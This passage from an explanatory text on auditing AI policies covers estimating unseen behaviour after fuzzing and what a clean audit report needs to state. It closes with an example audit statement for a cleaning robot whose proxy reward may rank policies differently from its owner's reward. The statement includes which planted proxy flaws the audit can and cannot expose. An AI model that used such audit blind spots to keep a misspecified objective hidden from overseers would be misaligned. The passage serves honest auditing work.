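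The method also assumes that every run is an independent draw from the same distribution, which isn't true of a directed search. Suppose a fuzzer takes the 12 runs that each showed a kind of behaviour seen only once, makes five slight variants of each, and gets the same behaviour from every variant. After 1,060 runs, no kind has occurred only once, so the estimate has fallen from 1.2% to zero. But the auditor learned nothing from the 60 extra runs about behaviour not yet seen. The auditor can avoid this by calculating the estimate from a separate random sample.

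Even a sound estimate covers only searches like the auditor's own. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), also by Böhme, describes the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the auditor's finds something the auditor missed.

### What to report after a clean run

Böhme wants security certificates to give statistical guarantees and state the conditions under which they hold. For a clean run, a reader needs six things to judge the result:

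1. The exact claim and the policy set it covers.
2. How the auditor chose the policies, and whether earlier results influenced later choices.
3. The number of independent samples. If five policies come from one training run, the report should give the number of training runs as well as the number of policies.
4. The oracle, with its rates of missed failures and false alarms if anyone has measured them.
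5. The upper bound on the failure rate, with its confidence level and the conditions of use it applies to.
6. The detection power against each named kind of flaw, with the number of flaws planted, the number found and the method of planting them.

A statement for the cleaning robot might read as follows.

> The auditor tested the claim that no two of the robot's eight deterministic policies form an inversion. The auditor drew 20 pairs at random, with replacement, from the 28 possible pairs and calculated both policies' exact values under the proxy and under the owner's stated reward of 1 per room. None of the pairs drawn was an inversion, so at 95% confidence, at most 3 of the 28 pairs are inversions. This audit has a calculated 52% chance of exposing a proxy that ignores two rooms and a 99% chance of exposing one that gives −1 for one room and 1 for each of the others. It cannot expose a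 proxy that ignores one room. The result does not cover policies that act at random or an owner whose preferences differ from the stated reward.

If an owner reads that the audit can't expose a proxy that ignores one room, they can ask for the three single-room tests, which would expose it.
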